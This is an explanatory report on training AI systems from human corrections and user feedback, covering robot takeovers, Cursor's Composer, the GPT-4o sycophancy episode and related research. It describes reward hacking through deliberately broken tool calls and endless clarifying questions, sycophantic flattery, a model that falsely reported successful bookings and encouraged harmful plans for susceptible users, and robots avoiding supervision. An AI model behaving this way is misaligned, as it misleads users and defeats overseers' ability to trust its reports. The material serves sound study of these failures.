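The bonus raises the estimated value of the human's action by 0.1 but does not raise the value of the action that made the rescue necessary. In simulations with a single critic, performance fell as the bonus increased, but with two critics it stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. The bonus loses influence as the robot improves, because human steps make up a shrinking share of the data. A small amount of direct imitation provides guidance early in training.

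In a test with four people supervising simulated robots, Q-OIL learned faster than the alternatives and needed fewer interventions, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve two-armed robots that already had a general-purpose policy. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with imitation but gave no bonus.

| Task | Q-OIL success | Comparison success | Time under human control, Q-OIL | Time under human control, comparison |
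|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee result comes from only ten test runs for each method. Imitation did well in simulations where the corrections came from a perfect expert, so the advantage of treating corrections as hints depends on how imperfect the corrections are.

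### Hesitant takeovers and coarse corrections

Operators give worse corrections when a robot is harder to control. *ROVE* (2026) studied a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, which an operator controls by moving their own body. At the start of a takeover, even skilled operators hesitated, pulled back a hand, or needed time to match the robot's posture. Adding these corrections to the training data with HG-DAgger taught the policy to hesitate too, and it did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

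The ROVE method divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, before the operator makes clear progress, and a recovery stage. It puts a large penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. The robot's failure and the operator's hesitation get low values because they come before the penalty, while the recovery after it can get a high value. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, the robot's success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent at erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent at putting bread in a toaster.

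*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an override as a preference for the human's action over the robot's. The system stores both actions and moves the policy towards the human's and away from the robot's. It makes this adjustment smaller when the robot's current choice already looks as good as the human's, and it still learns from the task reward.

A preference can be useful even if the human's action is only roughly right. In one test, on a task with a bag of sand, the operator only moved the robot away from danger instead of towards the goal. The preference-based method's success rate without human help fell from 68 to 52 percent, while the rate for a rival method that imitates corrections more directly fell from 66 to 30 percent.

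Readers should be cautious about comparisons between these methods, because each team tests its own against the others. HIL-SERL succeeded in every test in its original paper, but in the OHP-RL experiments its success rate was 98 percent on pressing a bell, 36 percent on pushing a ball and 16 percent on moving the sandbag. The tasks and training times differed, so these figures don't show which paper is right. A company choosing a method should try several with its own operators and the amount of training it can provide.

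### What to record

Whichever reading developers choose, they need to know who was in control at each step. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, measured how much this information helps. Their system, TIDE, labels each stretch of movement as human or robot, discards stretches that mix the two, and gives the label to the policy during training. After training, the robot always runs with the "human" label. In a test of inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, the robot completed an average of 80 percent of the task's stages. It completed 65 percent when trained without the labels and 67.5 percent when trained on only the human data. This was one task with 20 test runs per version, but labels take almost no effort to record.

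A log should also contain the action the policy chose, because the executed action alone doesn't show what the person rejected. OHP-RL needs both actions, and Langlois and Everitt's results depend on distinguishing them. Other useful entries are the exact start and end of the takeover, the model version, the operator, and whether the robot finished the task after getting control back. The log should begin well before the takeover, since the cause may be a stall that started several seconds earlier.

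Override data usually lacks the person's reason for stepping in, which is easy to collect. After a takeover, the operator could press one of four buttons: "unsafe", "stuck", "wrong goal" or "not the robot's fault". Developers could then penalise unsafe actions, treat the rescue of a stuck robot as a hint, and exclude takeovers that weren't the robot's fault from training. They should also keep failed runs. TIDE trained only on runs that ended in success, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the data.

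### Noticing that a model depends on being rescued

A policy's success rate in supervised training can overstate how well it works without help. Suppose a robot completes 92 of 100 supervised runs. The operator never steps in during 60 of them, and 57 of those succeed. The operator takes over at some point in the other 40, and 35 of those succeed. The robot's success rate on its own could be anywhere from 57 percent, if every run with a takeover would otherwise have failed, to 97 percent, if all of them would have succeeded. Developers can't narrow that range from the supervised data, so they have to run tests in which the operator takes over only to prevent damage, and count each takeover as a failure.

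A falling rate of human intervention isn't enough evidence that the robot is improving either. The operator may be getting tired, the robot may be avoiding places where people intervene, or other software may be rescuing it. In Lin, Deng and colleagues' *UniIntervene++* (2026), people controlled the robot for 0.77 percent of training steps, but human and automated help together accounted for 56 percent.

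That system tests the policy's ability by regularly withdrawing the automated help for a short time. The robot passes if it completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far. The unassisted periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the robot strays or becomes unsafe. On a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent during training, and its success rate in separate tests rose from 0 to 88 percent. Lin and colleagues didn't test the system without these checks, so it is unknown how much the checks contributed to learning, but the separate tests show that the trained robot could usually complete the task alone.

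Developers can check the same logs for signs that a robot is avoiding supervision. In the two-route example, the warning sign would be a fall in the share of trips through the supervised corridor while overrides *per supervised trip* stayed at one half. The total number of overrides would also fall, and a manager who saw only that number would conclude that the robot's behavior had improved.

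## Training on ratings, edits and other user reactions

An operator who takes over a robot arm shows the developer another way to do the task. Users of chatbots and programming agents usually give much less information. They might click thumbs-up, complain, or keep an edit the AI made. Companies train on these reactions because they are plentiful and cheap to collect, and because they come from people with real problems. But a model can learn to get favorable reactions without solving those problems.

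### From a click to a changed model

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on an answer and choose a "Love" reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers turned these reactions into a reward signal. They collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a 1 or 0 for whether the user chose "Love". Because most answers get no reaction, the researchers oversampled answers that received a "Love" until they made up 10 percent of the data. They then trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts how likely an answer is to get the reaction.

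A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, so it can supply the reward for each answer the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. The Meta system combined the "Love" score with scores from two other reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on expert annotators' choices, and the other penalised harmful answers. The "Love" data partly worked against safety, and filtering out unsafe examples helped only slightly.

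Annotators usually compare two answers instead of reacting to one. Developers often convert such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If 73 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the formula makes A's reward 1 point higher than B's. If they split evenly, the rewards are equal. The result is the same whether annotators preferred A because it was more accurate or because it flattered them.

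Before releasing an updated model, developers run it on fixed tests. They may also run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. After release, users' reactions to the new version become the data for the next update.

### Ratings and implicit feedback

Paid annotators follow written instructions to rate answers they won't use themselves. The people who do use the answers know what they wanted, but they seldom say whether they got it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined how 32 AI products ask users for feedback, and had 24 experts at eBay assess some of them. Common faults were hard-to-find feedback buttons, unclear wording, and little benefit to the person giving the feedback. A thumbs-down also doesn't show whether the answer was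 false, rude or too long.

Users who rate a system may differ from those who don't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 1 percent of the satisfied users and 15 percent of the others leave a rating. The company receives 9 thumbs-up and 15 thumbs-down, so most ratings are negative although 90 percent of users are satisfied. If a later version annoys people so much that they leave without rating it, the ratings will improve.

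Implicit feedback is any user reaction not given as a rating, such as keeping or deleting an edit. It covers many more users than ratings do, but developers have to guess what each reaction means.

| Reaction | Who gives it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Paid annotators | Whether the answer worked for the person who asked |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Users who choose to rate | Everyone else's opinion, and the reason for the vote |
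| Keeping or deleting an edit | Almost anyone who uses a coding agent | Bugs nobody has noticed, and good edits deleted because plans changed |
| An annoyed follow-up message | Users who are still trying | Users who gave up |
| Thanks | Polite users | Failures that the user forgave or couldn't see |

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding model Composer partly on implicit feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests it. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version to users. It sometimes releases several new versions a day.

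Composer learns mainly in simulated programming environments, but the person using a computer is harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real sessions avoids this problem. Because the cycle is short, the data also comes from the same version that is being trained, or from one almost identical to it. With older data, training could keep strengthening a habit after it had stopped being useful.

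In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. The two user measures are probably close to what the reward measured, so the tests show that training changed users' reactions as intended, but not that the code had fewer bugs.

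### Why broken tool calls paid off

Composer works by making tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

Suppose a success gets a reward of +1, a failure −1, and an attempt discarded because of a broken call 0. On a task with a 30 percent chance of success, trying has an expected reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. If the chance of success is p, the expected reward is 2p − 1. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so a broken call gets a higher reward on average than trying does on those tasks.

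A discarded example doesn't change the model directly. But training on the failures makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, which makes other actions more likely because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. Broken calls are among the few actions whose probability training never pushes back down.

Discarding broken calls also hides the drop in completed tasks. Suppose users bring 50 easy tasks, of which Composer completes 90 percent, and 50 hard ones, of which it completes 30 percent. It completes 45 + 15 = 60 tasks in total. If it starts making broken calls on all the hard tasks, it completes only 45. But the hard tasks are then missing from the data, so the recorded success rate rises from 60 percent to 90 percent (45 of 50).

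Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call now earns −1, while trying earns −0.4 on average. The expected reward for trying is 2p − 1, where p is the model's chance of completing the task, so trying is better whenever p is above zero.

### Why clarifying questions need a subtler fix

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Users sometimes need these questions, unlike broken tool calls, so counting every question as a failure would teach the model to guess.

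Suppose an edit has a 30 percent chance of success on each of two requests. One request is ambiguous, and an answer from the user would raise the chance to 80 percent. The other is clear but hard, and an answer wouldn't help. If asking a question earns a reward of 0, asking has a higher expected reward than editing in both cases. On the hard request, this is still true after the user answers, so the model can keep asking questions and never edit anything.

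One possible fix is to subtract 0.1 for each question and add the reward for the edit that eventually follows. On the ambiguous request, asking is then worth −0.1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.5.

| Request | Edit now | Ask, if questions earn 0 | Ask, if questions cost 0.1 and the later edit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Clear but hard | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |

The model now asks a question only when the answer helps. But the reward must also count sessions where the user leaves instead of answering. If the company discards those sessions, a question that drives the user away earns 0 again, which is another form of the broken-call problem.

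Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised. It hasn't published the new formula. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and complain when they can't. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward reflects what users want. In both of these cases it didn't, and staff had to notice the problem and fix the reward.

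Simulated training has similar problems. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions versions of the model that left long chains of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team added rewards for good behaviour and penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

Penalties of this kind can fail to correct specific mistakes in long tasks, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a written hint at the faulty step, such as a reminder of which tools exist. A "teacher" model given the hint assigns the wrong tool a lower probability, and training moves Composer's probabilities towards the teacher's for that step only.

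### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

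The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone changing the primary reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user proposes a bad business plan. The primary reward is 0.8 for a candid answer and 0.5 for a flattering one, while the reward based on users' votes is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The table shows the combined scores.

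| Weight on users' votes | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer wins once the votes have more than about 43 percent of the weight. Several small changes can together have the same effect. If the candid answer leads by 0.10 and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.04, it still wins after any two changes but loses after all three. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

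The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. That was weak evidence, because such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up votes.

OpenAI has expert testers talk to each model before release, and some warned that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose the good test results over these impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

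OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

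OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without the votes, so the only figure for how much the votes contributed is its own estimate. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Whether users want to hear the truth

Long-term satisfaction may be a poor safeguard, because people like to return to an AI that agrees with them. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports on a *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues. Answers from eleven models described users' actions as right 49 percentage points more often than human advisers' answers did. The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit forum posts on which most commenters had blamed the writer, and the models' answers supported the writer in 51 percent of cases.

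The same research included experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more than the challenging one and were more willing to return to it. Those who had the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they explained their thinking at greater length. The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effects as the agreeing one. Training a chatbot to increase repeat visits instead of thumbs-up votes would therefore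 probably still reward agreement.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the reward becomes a bias in the model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They consider training that maximises reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

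old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes. Suppose a model agrees with 40 percent of users' false claims, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting earns 0. With β = 1, the share rises to 64 percent, and with β = 2 to 83 percent. If the model agreed with only 1 percent of false claims to begin with, β = 2 would raise that to just 7 percent. Training amplifies a tendency most when the model often does both things, and it reduces sycophancy if corrections earn more.

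Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the example, a penalty of 1 would do this. The model would still agree with 40 percent of false claims, as it did before, so the penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy.

It is less clear how much of the bias comes from people's preferences. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

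The results behind these averages vary widely, though. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company's choice of raters and questions may matter as much as its decision to use human preferences.

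Two other teams tested models at different stages of training. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then usually on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

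Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that even models that had only been pretrained moved towards a wrong answer when the question included one, and more so if it was attributed to a professor. When a user objected to an answer the model had already given, these models mostly kept it, but every model with later training gave way more often.

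The two papers seem to conflict, because Yang and colleagues' pretrained models often abandoned correct answers under pressure. However, the simulated users in that study escalated to detailed arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a plain objection that gave no reason. Giving way to an argument may have a different cause from giving way to displeasure alone.

Neither result rules out thumbs-up votes as a cause of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update. Both studies used small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the training stages they compared used a live reward from ChatGPT's users. The results do show that a lot of sycophancy would remain if such a reward were removed.

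Some inappropriate agreement also appears after training, without any change to the model. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, the largest effect in their study.

### Behaviour aimed at the users who reward it

Agreeing with users is a mild way for a model to earn good ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what else a model might learn to do to earn them. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models.

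In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.

Few real users would reward that, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their plans, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

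Suppose 2 users in 100 give +1 for encouragement and −1 for a warning, and the other 98 do the reverse. Warning everyone gives an average reward of 0.96, and encouraging everyone gives −0.96. Warning the 98 and encouraging the 2 gives 1.00. That is only 0.04 higher than warning everyone, and a company might welcome it as a small improvement in satisfaction.

When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model's scores on existing sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were no different from before training, because such benchmarks rarely contain the cues that set off the behaviour. To detect it, a test would have to include conversations like those of the susceptible users.

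Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

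They also let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who looked only for openly bad intentions would have found few.

The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small susceptible group, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial products. Paid annotators are harder to target than users of a chatbot with a memory, because the model usually has no information about the annotators but may have a lot about its user.

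### Thanks for a failed task

A reaction can also mislead when no one is being manipulated. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models that did 30 simulated tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a "judge" accepted. In most experiments, the task was to use an online shop to buy a product that matched a request. When the judge knew the true outcome, a model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

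When the model evaluated its own attempts, its average score was 55 after one week and 27 after two. In a separate year-long test, the model also received the user's words before evaluating itself. Its average score ended at 5, lower than at the start.

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction, and that nightly training couldn't alter. One version counted polite farewells as approval, such as "thank you so much for trying to help me!" from a shopper who got nothing. Three of the five models using this judge were trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Their scores fell to 3 or below the next day and never recovered, mostly because the models had stopped buying anything.

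A stricter version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five models scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. But clear approval was rare, so they had only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were failures. The cause is unknown. The shortage of lessons may have contributed, but Kongsilp didn't test this by limiting a judge that knew the outcomes to the same number of lessons.

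A judge that relies on users' reactions can't recover information the users lack. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done its job. The judge correctly interpreted their thanks, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23 percent of the test tasks before training and 4 percent after.

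On airline requests, the customers' reactions were misleading. Before any training, the judge detected approval after 30 percent of failed tasks but only 6 percent of successful ones. This is likely in part because some of these tasks required the agent to refuse, and people rarely thank an agent for refusing.

The customer-service models also got worse when they learned only from true successes, with the larger one falling to 13 percent, so misleading thanks explain only part of the decline. All the users were simulated, and the models were tiny by current standards. A larger model might judge its own work better, but a customer's thanks would still not show whether a hidden database entry was correct. Kongsilp suggests learning only from verdicts that users could check, and adding later evidence, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking.

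### Keeping feedback as notes

A developer can also store feedback outside the model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had an AI agent write a short "when this happens, do that" rule after each customer-service conversation. The agent could search these rules in later conversations, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

The agent attempted each of 97 difficult banking tasks four times. In one condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could note only what to avoid. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

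| Model | No notes | Notes from success or failure | Notes from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The notes also worked across models. Mistral succeeded in 28.9 percent of attempts with Claude's notes, better than with its own, and Claude succeeded in 31.4 percent with Mistral's. A company could therefore keep the notes when it changes models. It could also read them and delete a bad rule, which is much easier than finding the effect of one bad example inside a trained network.

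Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. Their agent saw the same tasks repeatedly, so the gains may be smaller on new kinds of request. The feedback was also always correct. If the agent had relied on thanks from the customers in Kongsilp's study, it would have recorded rules that lead to failure. A note containing a rule about bank fees can correct a mistake, but a note about the user's opinions can lead the model to agree with them.

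### How giving feedback changes trust

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found that giving users a say in a system can make them trust it less. Companies sometimes invite corrections partly because they expect them to increase trust. In the study, participants reviewed a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only marked whether the system was right, while others also corrected the boxes.

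Participants who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. Telling participants that it was learning from their feedback made no significant difference. People in all groups thought it was getting worse over time, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

The effect disappeared in experiments where people adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic. Which words belong on such a list is partly a matter of opinion. Participants in these experiments thought the system was improving, though again it wasn't. The researchers had expected people to see such changes as fitting the system to their own view instead of repairing its mistakes.

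Staff who correct an AI all day may therefore come to rely on it too little. Their later overrides could reflect that distrust and may also become training data. An employer can check for this distrust by asking staff to estimate the AI's accuracy and comparing their estimates with its measured accuracy on a random sample of cases, including those nobody needed to correct.

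## Anticipating how people, data and model change over repeated rounds

A test before launch covers only the first round of a feedback loop. The model's outputs change people's decisions, those decisions change what happens to patients or customers and what the staff learn, and all of this ends up in the data for the next model. For example, staff who lose trust in an AI will override it more often, and developers may train the next version on those overrides.

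The feedback loop can run through outcomes, people's judgement or people's skill. A warning may lead doctors to prevent the complication it predicts, so the records show a patient who never seemed at risk. A doctor who sees a biased tool's readings every day may start to read images as the tool does, and then label the next training set. A doctor who leaves searching to a tool may get worse at it. Users' votes on a chatbot's answers and their changing approval habits can feed a similar loop.

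### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction is performative when it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a warning leads a hospital to treat a patient in time.

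Suppose a model predicts how often a bad outcome, such as an infection or a default, will occur, and

observed rate = 0.10 + k × predicted rate

The number k describes how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. It is negative if warnings prompt treatment and positive if predictions are self-fulfilling. After each round, the developers retrain the model to predict the rate they just observed.

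| Predicted rate | k = −0.5 (warnings prompt treatment) | k = +0.5 (predictions fulfil themselves) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one retraining | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After two | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| After three | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| After four | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Settles near | 0.067 | 0.20 |

In the middle column, the first model predicts no infections, staff take no precautions, and 10 percent of patients get infected. The retrained model predicts 10 percent, staff take precautions, and the rate falls to 5 percent. The next model predicts 5 percent, staff ease them slightly, and the rate rises to 7.5 percent.

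Retraining stops changing the model once its prediction equals the rate of the bad outcome it produces, which happens at 0.10 / (1 − k). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that point by k, so the predictions settle only if k is between −1 and 1. At k = −1, they alternate between 0.10 and 0. At k = 1, they rise by 10 percentage points a round until the bad outcome happens to everyone.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the model's numbers change by one unit. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss function, and β a limit on how fast its slope can change. Retraining converges on a single model if

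ε < γ / β

For squared error in the example, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of k, which gives the condition above. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic app might predict a jam on a road, so drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, and the drivers return and jam it.

### The stable model and the best one

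Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data it would produce. A stable model and an optimal model can be different.

With k = +0.5, the stable model predicts 20 percent and is perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.16. A model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 0.10, because only 10 percent of people would then have the bad outcome. But retraining would change that model's prediction from 0 to 10 percent in the first round.

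With k = −0.5, the model with the smallest error predicts 17.5 percent. Staff respond with so much care that the rate falls to 1.25 percent. The prediction is 14 times the actual rate, but the model's error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.039 compared with 0.062.

The model with the smallest error isn't always better for the people concerned, though it is in both of these cases. Suppose predictions fulfil themselves as before, with k = +0.5, but the rate of the bad outcome would be 40 percent without any prediction. Predicting the bad outcome for everyone then gives the smallest error, because it raises the actual rate to 90 percent, and an outcome that common is easy to predict. Developers therefore have to compare models by the outcomes they lead to as well as by their errors.

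The stable model and the best model are close together when the performative effect is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart when the effect is stronger, and they identify conditions under which developers can search for the best model directly. But developers seldom know in advance how people will respond to a model, so they may have to find out by trying different models on real people.

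### A useful warning that spoils its own data

In medicine, a prediction model can look worse because it helped patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how this affects discrimination, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a patient who will have the outcome than for one who won't.

Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk patients, of whom 40 would have a heart attack without treatment, and 100 low-risk patients, of whom 10 would. The hospital used to treat nobody. It now treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20 percent, and only 15 of the high-risk patients have a heart attack. Treatment guided by the model has prevented 25 heart attacks, but the model's discrimination has fallen from 0.70 to 0.56, and its prediction of 40 percent for the high-risk group looks far too high.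 A team that monitors only accuracy might withdraw the model.

Retraining could be just as harmful. The new model would learn that these patients have a 15 percent risk, which is below the treatment threshold. The hospital would stop treating them, and 40 would again have heart attacks. The next model would learn the 40 percent risk, and the hospital would resume treatment.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

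In van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

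The paper gives no survival figures for this example, so suppose that with treatment, 70 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 50 of 100 with fast tumours survive for six months. Without treatment, only 30 of those with fast tumours do. Using the model therefore leads to 20 more deaths, yet its discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because its predictions of death come true more often.

Better discrimination can be a good or a bad sign, depending on what the hospital did before and whom it treats now. The table gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' results.

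| Treated before | Treated now | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients with a bad outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients with a bad outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration can mislead too. The paper proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts basing treatment on it, the model has not changed any outcomes and so was useless for those decisions.

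These results assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model adds one yes-or-no feature. The evidence consists of proofs and simulated data, in which harmful self-fulfilling models appeared under ordinary treatment effects. It shows that a hospital can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model is harmful, and has to compare patient outcomes under the old and new treatment rules. It doesn't show how many hospitals use harmful self-fulfilling models.

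### Learning an AI's bias

An AI can also change the judgements people make before seeing its answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and its output was "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

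The classifier amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If labels are random but 53 percent of them say "sad", a classifier does best by always answering "sad", and one trained on such labels did so. When the researchers took correct labels and switched just enough of them to create the same 3-point bias, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 points. It was about 1 point when the classifier was trained on the correct labels alone.

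A new group of participants then worked with the biased classifier for 300 trials. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had called 49.9 percent of the sets more sad. While working with it, they called an average of 56.3 percent more sad in their first answers, rising to 61.4 percent by the last block of trials.

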